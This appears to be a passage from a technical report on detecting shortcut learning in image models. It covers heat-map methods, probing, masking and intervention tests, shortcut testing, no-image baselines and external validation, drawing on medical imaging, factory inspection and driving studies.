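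Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues showed how this can happen in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), and their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), gives the figures. They built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. All the images of COVID-19 patients came from a public collection on GitHub, while most of the negative images came from an American collection that ended in 2015.

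The detector reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on 140 test images. It correctly classified all 45 negative images from the older collection, but wrongly flagged 40% of the 25 negative images from GitHub. The easy images from the older collection had raised the average. The 40% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 25 images.

To find the cause, the team used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from printed text in both images. The method did not require diagnostic labels or a record of which collection an image came from.

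PubMedCLIP is adapted from CLIP, a general model trained to match images to captions from the internet, a task in which printed text helps. CLIP relied partly on a logo when comparing pictures of garbage trucks. Its accuracy in classifying eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the team added a logo to every image. Two other foundation models did not have this weakness, but they responded to people in pictures of fish. On a rebalanced set containing only fish pictures with people, their accuracy fell by about 4 and 8 percentage points.

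The industrial example in the same study is more worrying. Factories often train inspection software only on pictures of flawless products, since defects are rare and varied, and the software flags any item that looks different. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every such detector in its experiments relied on irrelevant features for at least some images.

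Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector that compares each new picture with similar training pictures, pixel by pixel. On bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, it missed only 4% of defects. The heat maps mostly highlighted the defects, but also some of the background. When the team separated coarse patterns from fine detail, they found the background's contribution came mostly from fine detail.

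They then replaced the software that shrinks the pictures with software that smooths them properly. This improved the picture quality but removed the fine detail the detector depended on, and the share of missed defects rose to 26%. A more sophisticated detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, also fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A factory could cause the same failure with a routine software update.

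A data audit could not have predicted this, because every training picture showed a flawless product. The label never varied, so its entropy and the utility of every attribute were zero. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that shortcuts in models trained without labels come less from the data than from the way the models learn.

### Probing an embedding

Heat maps show where a cue might be, but some attributes are spread across the whole image. Probing tests whether the model's embeddings contain information about an attribute by training a small classifier to predict the attribute from them. For example, an auditor could convert 1,000 X-rays into embeddings, train the classifier to predict the patient's sex from 800 of them, and test it on the other 200. If it does much better than chance, the embeddings encode sex. This resembles G-AUDIT's detectability test, except that the input is the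 model's representation of the image. As in that test, the auditor should control for the diagnosis.

In the best-known case, Gichoya and colleagues found in 2022 that models could predict a patient's race from chest X-rays. *ShortKit-ML* credits this work with helping to make demographic shortcuts a central concern in medical imaging.

ShortKit-ML is a software toolkit that combines probing with other ways of searching embeddings. Its developers ran 13 methods on embeddings from two American chest X-ray collections. In one model, a simple probe identified sex with an F1 score of 0.990. Simple probes did not detect race in any of the models, although several other methods flagged it. The developers suggest that race information may be spread across the embedding in a way that a simple probe cannot detect. If so, a probe's failure to find an attribute doesn't show that the model hasn't encoded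 it.

False alarms weaken the evidence on race, however. Three of the 13 methods raised an alarm on every set of random data that contained no shortcut, and two more did so when the embeddings had 512 numbers each. After the developers excluded the first three, the number of methods that flagged race fell from 6 or 7 out of 13 to 3 or 4 out of 10 in the CheXpert collection, and from 5 out of 13 to 2 out of 10 in the MIMIC-CXR collection. Requiring at least 7 methods out of 12 to agree eliminated false alarms in the artificial tests, but no attribute reached 7 in the full MIMIC-CXR sample.

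Even a perfect probe only shows that the information is available. Suppose an embedding has two numbers: e₁ measures fluid around the lungs, and e₂ records the patient's sex. A diagnostic model might calculate its output as

output = 2 × e₁ + 0 × e₂

A probe would predict the patient's sex from e₂ without error, yet changing e₂ would never change the diagnosis, because its weight is 0. If that weight were 0.5, the diagnosis would depend on sex, but the probe would give the same result because it uses only the embedding, not the weights applied to it. Since men's and women's chests differ, a model that represents anatomy well will probably encode sex whether or not it uses it.

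*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head, a component that weights different patches of an image, in a model applied to chest X-rays. On one X-ray, the head gave 35% of its weight to a patch of printed text, 68 times what an even spread would give. It strongly favoured the corners in 123 of 200 X-rays. The head is therefore a good candidate for further testing, but other parts of the model might not use its output.

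### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

The horse tag shows that heat maps can expose an unknown shortcut. But we can't learn from published successes how often someone looks at a faulty model's maps and sees nothing wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) by building models with known faults.

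The researchers used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, and linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. For example, they put a tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They then added the cue to images that a model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the linked class, and as clean if it switched less than 10% for all three cues.

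The team compared heat maps from four methods using a measure of visual similarity. On its scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Heat maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
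| Faulty and clean models on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging because an inspector who already suspects the tag can confirm it. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps partly highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it. The third row covers an inspector who sees only untagged images. Three of the four methods scored below 0.40 in this case, so the maps from the two models did differ. But a real inspector has no clean model for comparison and would not know anything was wrong. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably, even when the inspector knew about the blur.

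Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Without a warning about shortcuts, people who saw only the faulty model's predictions gave it a median of 4, and people who also saw heat maps gave it 3. The maps made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. A warning did not lower the rating from people who saw heat maps. Only the group that had both a warning and a different tool, TCAV, gave a median below 3. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user specifies. The ratings may not carry over to hospitals, because the participants were not radiologists judging X-rays.

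### Heat maps that miss the disease

A heat map can also look medically sensible without showing how the model reached its answer. In October 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad published an audit of four models that interpret chest X-rays: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. A Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), describes the results. The researchers compared the models' attention maps with radiologists' markings in three public datasets and an extra group of patients with collapsed lungs.

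In typical cases, the maps were no more accurate than a simple template of where each disease usually appears. A map could therefore highlight the right part of the lung without reflecting anything in that patient's X-ray. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma beat the template only in unusual cases. When radiologists rated maps for 124 cases, their judgements also differed from the automatic scores, and they sometimes preferred a broader highlighted area to a more exact one. So a doctor's impression that a map looks right is weak evidence.

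*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports a similar problem. On 637 cases, MedGemma put 3.7% of its attention inside the box marking the disease, less than in randomly placed boxes. Conventional classifiers trained on chest X-rays did better, but their heat maps still often miss the finding. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the heat map's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with one classifier and 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

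When a map doesn't match radiologists' markings, the model may have relied on something other than the disease, or the map may be a poor account of the model. Comparing the map with the markings cannot show which. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) gives a reason to doubt attention maps in particular. When a model gave a correct answer for one scan in a pair and a wrong answer for the other, the two attention maps were still quite similar, with average similarity scores of about 0.7, where 1 means identical.

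### The case for heat maps

Supporters of heat maps can reasonably reply that Adebayo and colleagues tested neither LRP nor SpRAy, and that their test for unknown shortcuts used only images without the cue. An auditor with the developer's data would have many images that contain the cue, even without knowing which ones. SpRAy was designed to find the pattern among such images, which is how it found the padding. Kauffmann and colleagues' analysis of fine detail also suggests that a more specialised map can expose a cue, such as a blur, that is invisible in an ordinary one. The poor results for attention maps do not necessarily apply to LRP, which calculates its scores differently.

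Contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It also argues that the field has no agreed way to evaluate explanations, so it proposes a common measure for comparing different kinds.

The horse tag and the padding are real discoveries, but they only partly support this reply, because nobody knows how many shortcuts SpRAy missed in the same models. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from connected researchers. Wojciech Samek helped develop SpRAy and co-wrote the 2025 studies by Pahde and Kauffmann and their colleagues. An odd cluster is a good reason to investigate a model, but normal-looking heat maps are not a good reason to approve it until an independent team has hidden shortcuts in models and tested whether auditors using SpRAy can find them.

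### What access each method needs

These methods require very different levels of access, which largely determines who can use them.

| Method | Access to the model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| LRP and SpRAy | Weights and internal signals | Many images, and a person to judge the clusters |
| Clustering inside the model | Weights and internal signals | As above, plus a few examples of an artefact to find more |
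| BiLRP | Weights and internal signals of the foundation model | Pairs of images, but no labels |
| TCAV | Internal signals and gradients | Example images of each suspected concept |
| Probing | Embeddings only | A recorded attribute for each case |
| Shortcut groups | Enough access to compute heat maps | A recorded attribute, and balanced data to train two more models |

A developer has all of this, and a regulator could demand it. Probing is the easiest method for an outsider to use, since a supplier could release embeddings without revealing the model's weights. But 7 of the 20 methods in ShortKit-ML need more than embeddings, such as the model's internals or examples of a concept.

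Most buyers have limited access to the model. A hospital whose software returns only a diagnosis and a confidence score cannot use any of the methods in the table, but it can still cover up a ruler in a photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes.

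## Changing the input and measuring the response

An intervention test scores the same case twice, once with a suspected cue and once without it, and measures how far the output moves.

Scoring a photograph, removing the ruler and scoring it again gives stronger evidence than comparing photographs that happen to have rulers with photographs that don't. In the earlier example, lesions with a ruler were malignant twice as often as the rest, so a model that ignored rulers and judged every lesion correctly would still score those lesions higher on average. The two groups might also differ in clinic, camera and age. Editing one photograph keeps the lesion and all of these the same, so any change in the score comes from the edit.

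Suppose a program flags a lesion when its score is 0.5 or more, and an auditor adds a ruler to five photographs.

| Lesion | Score without ruler | Score with ruler | Change | Decision flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | No |
| B | 0.42 | 0.61 | +0.19 | Yes |
| C | 0.48 | 0.55 | +0.07 | Yes |
| D | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 | No |
| E | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 | No |

The first measure is the mean change in score:

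mean change = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ with cue) − f(xᵢ without cue)]

Here f(xᵢ) is the score for case i, n is the number of cases, and the mean change is 0.50 / 5, or 0.10. The second measure is the share of decisions that flip, which is two in five, or 40%. Either measure can mislead on its own. If a ruler raised half the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the mean change would be zero. And a large change may flip no decisions if the sample contains only cases with scores far from the threshold. It also helps to count flips in each direction separately, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary biopsy, while a false reassurance leads to a missed cancer.

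### Hiding the lungs

An auditor can test for shortcuts without listing suspected cues by blacking out the part of the image where the disease should be and checking whether the model can still detect it. Bissoto and colleagues did this with skin lesions. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did it with chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye, and asked a doctor to attempt the same task.

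The X-rays were 93,203 images from PadChest, a public collection, and the networks had to detect five conditions, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The team made four masked versions of each X-ray. Two hid the lungs, either along their exact outline or with a rectangle that also covered the heart. The other two kept only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle. They trained separate networks on each version and on the complete X-rays, then tested each network on every version.

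Networks trained only on X-rays with the rectangle masked out still did well on X-rays masked in the same way. Their AUC was at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex, and the direction of the X-ray beam, reached 0.72 and 0.60, so these three attributes do not fully explain the result.

That experiment shows that the edges of the X-rays contain usable information, but not that an ordinary network uses it. Testing that requires networks trained on complete X-rays. On all five conditions, these networks did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. With only the lungs visible, they performed close to chance or below it on three of the five.

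Some signs of disease lie outside the lungs. Fluid collects in the space around them, and an enlarged heart remains visible when a mask follows the lungs' outline. The networks could have used such signs, so the team asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. The ones with hidden lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and he found two, one of them an enlarged heart. The comparison was small and had a single reader, who also did not know the direction of the beam, but it makes it unlikely that the networks succeeded by finding signs a doctor would recognise.

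### A shortcut in the right place

The eye photographs gave a more reassuring picture at first. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in a collection of 1,345 photographs from three cameras. Doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. These are the results for networks trained and tested on the same version of the photographs:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
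|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, cut out exactly | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks performed best with the disc alone, and without the disc they did about as well as guessing, as expected if they had learned to recognize the disease.

Sourget and colleagues then tested the effect of disc size. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow in its centre, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. The team enlarged the visible area in the photographs of either the sick or the healthy group and left the other group's unchanged. The networks trained on cut-out discs reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there up to the largest. These networks were evidently sensitive to how much of the picture was visible, which corresponded to disc size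 in their training data.

The AUCs in the table could not reveal this, because the size of the disc and the hollow in its centre are visible in the same place, so a mask hides or shows both together. Heat maps, which did highlight the disc in this study, have the same weakness. The finding applies most directly to networks trained on cut-out discs, where the black surround makes the size obvious. Networks trained on whole photographs may depend on size less, but any that do depend on it will work less well for some patients than others, because typical disc size varies between populations.

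### Shortcut testing

An auditor can't remove a patient's age from a chest X-ray the way they can erase a ruler from a photograph. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues change the model instead. They train many versions that encode age to different degrees and check whether those that encode it more strongly are also less fair.

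They define a shortcut more narrowly than most researchers do. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model may have good reason to use it. They count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age, that share the same internal features.
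2. Vary the weight of the age output during training. A positive weight rewards features that reveal age, and a negative weight penalises them. The team tried 25 weights with five random starts each, which produced 125 models.
3. Probe each model's features for age, and record the probe's average error in years. A larger error means that the model encodes less about age.
4. Measure how unfair each model is, by calculating how steeply its rates of correct and false alarms change with age.
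5. Calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unfairness, leaving out models with an AUC below 0.8.

The unfairness score s in step 4 is the average steepness of two fitted curves, one for patients with the disease and one for patients without it. An age difference of Δa years multiplies performance by roughly e^(s × Δa). If s = 0.01, a ten-year difference multiplies performance by e^0.1, or about 1.105, which is a change of about 10.5%.

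A negative correlation in step 5 points to a shortcut, because it means that models that encode less about age are fairer. Brown and colleagues first applied the method to detecting fluid around the lungs in a public X-ray collection. To check the method, they removed selected patients to make one version of the data where age and disease were strongly linked and another where the ages roughly matched. Finally, they applied it to acne in a dermatology model.

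| Task and data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, strengthened link | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, matched ages | Close to zero | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The three results for fluid are what a working test should produce. The shortcut could not be detected from the ordinary performance score, since the mean AUC was 0.882 on the original data and 0.901 where the link was strengthened. It could not be detected from the amount of age information in the model either. Among models with similar age errors, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after training on matched ages and by 47% after training on the strengthened link.

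The team also tested whether race acted as a shortcut in detecting enlarged hearts, after Gichoya and colleagues found that networks can recognise race in X-rays. Here a higher number meant that the model encoded race more strongly, so a positive correlation would indicate a shortcut. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so a developer could switch to one of them.

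The acne model's unfairness did not change reliably with the amount of age information it encoded, although age looked like an obvious shortcut. Patients with acne were much younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues list other possible causes of unequal performance, such as a condition that looks different in some groups, or less reliable labels. If one of these is responsible, the developer needs more pictures of older patients or better diagnoses, and removing age information from the model would not help.

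The acne result does not completely rule out shortcut learning, though. Its correlation of −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, and the two fall on opposite sides of a conventional significance threshold. The method tests for a link but does not measure how much harm it does. It can also mislead when some groups are small.

Its biggest drawback for an audit is that the model has to be retrained many times. This requires the training data and code, which outside auditors and hospitals usually don't have. The result also describes the training method rather than the particular trained model on sale. However, a developer could run the test before release, and a regulator could ask to see the results.

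### Taking the image away

Many newer systems accept a written question with an image, so they may be able to answer from the question alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University preprint released in March, tested this by asking models questions about images without providing the images. The study covered 12 models and had not yet been peer-reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*.

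The models answered 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without being given the images. On average, they described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. One model diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan that did not exist. Newer models may behave differently, but hospitals should repeat this test, which can be done in an afternoon, because uploads sometimes fail.

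The same method, called a no-image baseline, can also check the test data. The auditor runs the whole test with images, then again without them, keeping the wording the same. On 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 44% (456 questions) without them. Asadi and colleagues divide the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them to get a "mirage score", here 71%. Across four models and six sets of questions, the average scores were between 70% and 80%.

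The ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat because it counts lucky guesses. The microscope questions have five options, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracy figures lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The effect is larger for yes-or-no questions, such as those in one radiology set. A model that is right 70% of the time with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 71%.

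A high score without the image mainly indicates a poor test. The model may have used the patient's history in the question, which is legitimate, or it may have seen the questions during training or picked up patterns in how people write them. None of this proves that the model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does. To investigate that, an auditor has to compare answers to the same question. *Mirage Probes* (2026) does this by matching each response given with the image to the response given without it. An auditor could also substitute another patient's image and check whether the answer changes when it should.

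The wording of a no-image test affects the result. Test developers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when researchers left the image out without mentioning it, so the usual test probably understates how many questions a model can answer from the text alone.

A stricter check is to train a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it beat every leading model in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A hospital should not use questions like these to decide whether a system can read X-rays.

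Deleting the bad questions only partly solves the problem. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three sets. On the remaining microscope questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4%, worse than guessing. The filter probably keeps many questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The filtered sets may be useful for ranking the models, as they propose, but the scores do not measure how well a model can see.

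### Road signs and pedestrians

Driving systems can also perform well while relying on the wrong inputs. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites work in which systems achieved competitive driving scores using only the car's motion and navigation instructions.

*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, by Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), is the most direct recent attempt to separate an object from its background in driving. They generated artificial pictures of 82 types of German road sign. In half of the datasets, each sign appeared where drivers would expect it, such as a wild animal warning in the countryside. In the other half, the software chose town or country backgrounds at random. Networks trained on typical backgrounds could use the scenery as a cue, and comparison with the random backgrounds would show whether they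 did.

The effect was consistent but tiny. In 16 of 18 comparisons, accuracy was lowest for networks trained on typical backgrounds and tested on random ones. But for one of these networks, accuracy on signs seen from the front was 99.89% with typical backgrounds and 99.80% with random ones, a difference of about 44 pictures in 49,200. The signs were nearly always legible, so the networks could classify them with little help from the background. The background could matter more in snow or fog, which Sielemann and colleagues suggest including in future tests.

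Backgrounds can matter much more in everyday photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained models on backgrounds alone, and the models identified the type of object about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Sielemann and colleagues also made heat maps, which suggest that attention to the background is not always a fault, although it is usually read as one. Networks trained to recognise signs of several shapes gave more weight to the background than networks trained on a single shape, probably because they needed to see where the sign ended.

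Other driving tests change the scene in front of the car. *Fail2Drive* (2026) uses a simulator to add things a car should ignore, such as an advertisement with a picture of a walking child, or a crowd standing on the pavement. The crowd tests whether a model has learned to react to pedestrians wherever they stand, which is a plausible shortcut because pedestrians normally appear in that simulator only when they matter to the situation.

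An audit can also do the opposite and add something that the system *should* react to. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into the vehicle's path in more than 4,000 real driving scenes and compared each model's planned route before and after. Most of the six models reacted weakly. In 35% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed the road, one model's two plans differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. Even in the best combination of model and hazard, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

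Two of the models write out their reasoning before they plan a route. That reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, so these models seem to have detected the pedestrian but still failed to brake hard enough. An output that stays the same shows that the evidence did not affect the decision, but not where in the system the evidence was lost.

### When the edit itself moves the score

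The main objection to intervention tests is that an edited image may be unlike anything the model has seen before. A black rectangle that hides the lungs also adds a large dark object with sharp edges, which may itself change the score. This weakens the finding that networks trained on complete chest X-rays did badly when only the lungs were visible, because the unfamiliar masks may partly explain the result. Sourget and colleagues acknowledge that a mask can distort features at the edge of the lungs.

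One way to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar black areas is to train new networks on masked images. These networks still perform well without the lungs, but this tests a new network, not the product a hospital is considering buying. A mask cut exactly to the lungs' outline also reveals their size and shape, a separate flaw that a rectangular mask addresses.

For a finished product, the auditor can add a sham edit as a comparison. Suppose pasting a ruler into the images raises the mean score by 0.10. The auditor then pastes a plain strip of the same size and brightness in the same place. If the strip raises the score by 0.08, most of the effect is not specific to rulers. If it raises the score by only 0.01, the ruler is a much better explanation.

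Theodoridis and colleagues took the precaution of changing only the pixels of the inserted object and its shadow, whereas methods that regenerate the whole picture may alter other things too. A separate, widely used detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so the models' weak reactions are unlikely to be because the pedestrians were unrecognisable.

They then trained one of the models to brake for such hazards, which risked teaching it to brake at any trace of editing. To prevent this, they added an equal number of training scenes in which the same objects stood safely outside the car's path. They also tested the model on 308 unedited scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle just ahead, changing only the speed reading so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. The retrained model produced a safe plan in 54.2% of these tests, up from 6.8%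 before retraining. Because the images were unedited, editing marks cannot explain the improvement.

An unchanged score also needs checking. If a photograph contains two signs of the same clinic, such as a ruler and a particular camera's colours, removing the ruler may not change the score because the model can still identify the clinic from the colours. The auditor can remove the cues together as well as separately, but only if someone has thought of both.

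The most convincing pairs of images involve no editing. Kauffmann and colleagues changed only the software that shrinks the images, so the missed defects could not be blamed on an unnatural picture. A clinic can do something similar by photographing a lesion with and without a ruler beside it. It should also take a second photograph without the ruler, because the score may change slightly whenever the camera moves, and the ruler's effect has to be larger than that change.

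## Testing at other sites and within subgroups

In an external test, the auditor runs the system on cases from a place that supplied none of the training data and compares the score with the developer's. Unlike an intervention test, this requires neither a suspected cue nor a guess about where in the image it lies. In a stratified test, the auditor separately scores cases with and without a given attribute, for example patients from the emergency department and patients from the wards.

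Both tests need only the system's outputs and reliable diagnoses, plus a record of the attribute for the stratified test, so a hospital can run them without seeing how the product works internally. A carmaker could compare cities in the same way, and a factory could compare production lines, but all the evidence here comes from medicine.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%), or from Indiana University's network (1.0%). The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana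 images for testing. These are the AUCs on images that the networks had not seen:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored a high 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two hospitals' images, and only there did it improve on the networks trained at a single hospital. On either hospital's images alone, it did about as well as a network trained only at that hospital.

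The explanation is that the AUC measures how often a model ranks the sick patient higher in a pair of one sick and one healthy patient. At the pneumonia rates above, about 73% of these pairs in the mixed set have a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. In about 2% of pairs the hospitals are reversed, and in the other 25% both patients come from the same hospital. Counting the same-hospital pairs as ties gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images.

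A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Metal tokens on the scans helped, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

The team then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied between sets.

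| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on mixed images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the two scores were almost the same. This is stronger evidence than the first table because the team changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

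However, a large fall doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse than others. In the first table, the score of the network trained on both hospitals fell furthest, from 0.931 to 0.815, but 0.815 was also the best score in Indiana. The fall mostly measures how much the test at the training hospitals overstated the model's performance elsewhere. A buyer should compare the external scores, with some caution, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

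Training and testing at a single hospital would not avoid the problem. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, and it was right every time. The departments used different makes of scanner, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the department as a shortcut too.

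### Other reasons for a lower score

A system can do worse at a new hospital without relying on any shortcut. Suppose it detects 95% of severe pneumonias and 60% of mild ones. Its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of cases are severe, but 67% at a clinic where only 20% are. An auditor can check for this by measuring sensitivity separately for severe and mild cases. If both rates are the same at both sites, the case mix explains the drop.

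The case mix varied between sites in the pneumonia study. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients who were too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels differed as well. Software labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. In Indiana, people labelled the images from the reports. Zech and colleagues point out that a model may even score higher at a new site if the labels from the hospital where it was trained were unreliable and the new site has chosen clear cases.

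Image quality is another possible cause. A hospital with older equipment may produce blurrier images that hide small signs of disease. The auditor can check whether doctors also find these images harder to read.

AUC, sensitivity and specificity are better for detecting shortcuts than the share of alarms that are correct, because they don't depend directly on how common a disease is. The network trained at Mount Sinai was correct in 48.2% of its alarms there but only 1.1% in Indiana, with the threshold set to catch at least 95% of cases at each site. Most of the drop came from the rarity of pneumonia in Indiana, where only about 1.7% of alarms would have been correct even with the same specificity as at Mount Sinai. A hospital still needs to know what share of its alarms will be false before it buys the system.

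A model can score lower on a different set of patients from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a partly overlapping period. To investigate the drop, they retrained and fine-tuned the model on the second set and redrew the first set's training sample 200 times. An auditor who saw the same drop at another hospital might wrongly attribute it to the change of hospital.

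### Swapped markers on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, went furthest in ruling out other explanations. Early in the pandemic, many developers took COVID-19-positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so every difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The team recreated this setup with 408 positive images from a GitHub collection and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH, much like the data used for the detector that Kauffmann and colleagues examined.

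Networks trained on these images did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The team then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks also did well on images from their own source but badly on images from elsewhere. The positive cases in the Spanish data came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, and the two groups were collected at different times.

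The team tested several less worrying explanations for the gap. Simpler networks might have been less prone to shortcuts, but the gap remained when the team tried them. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal X-rays. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They also looked for the shortcuts directly. Heat maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, so they swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million, and its odds for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280. (The preprint reports changes in log odds of 13.85 and −5.63.) As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had significantly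 less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, also raised the odds sharply. These figures come from individual images and don't give the average effect, but they confirm that the model used the markers and the patient's position.

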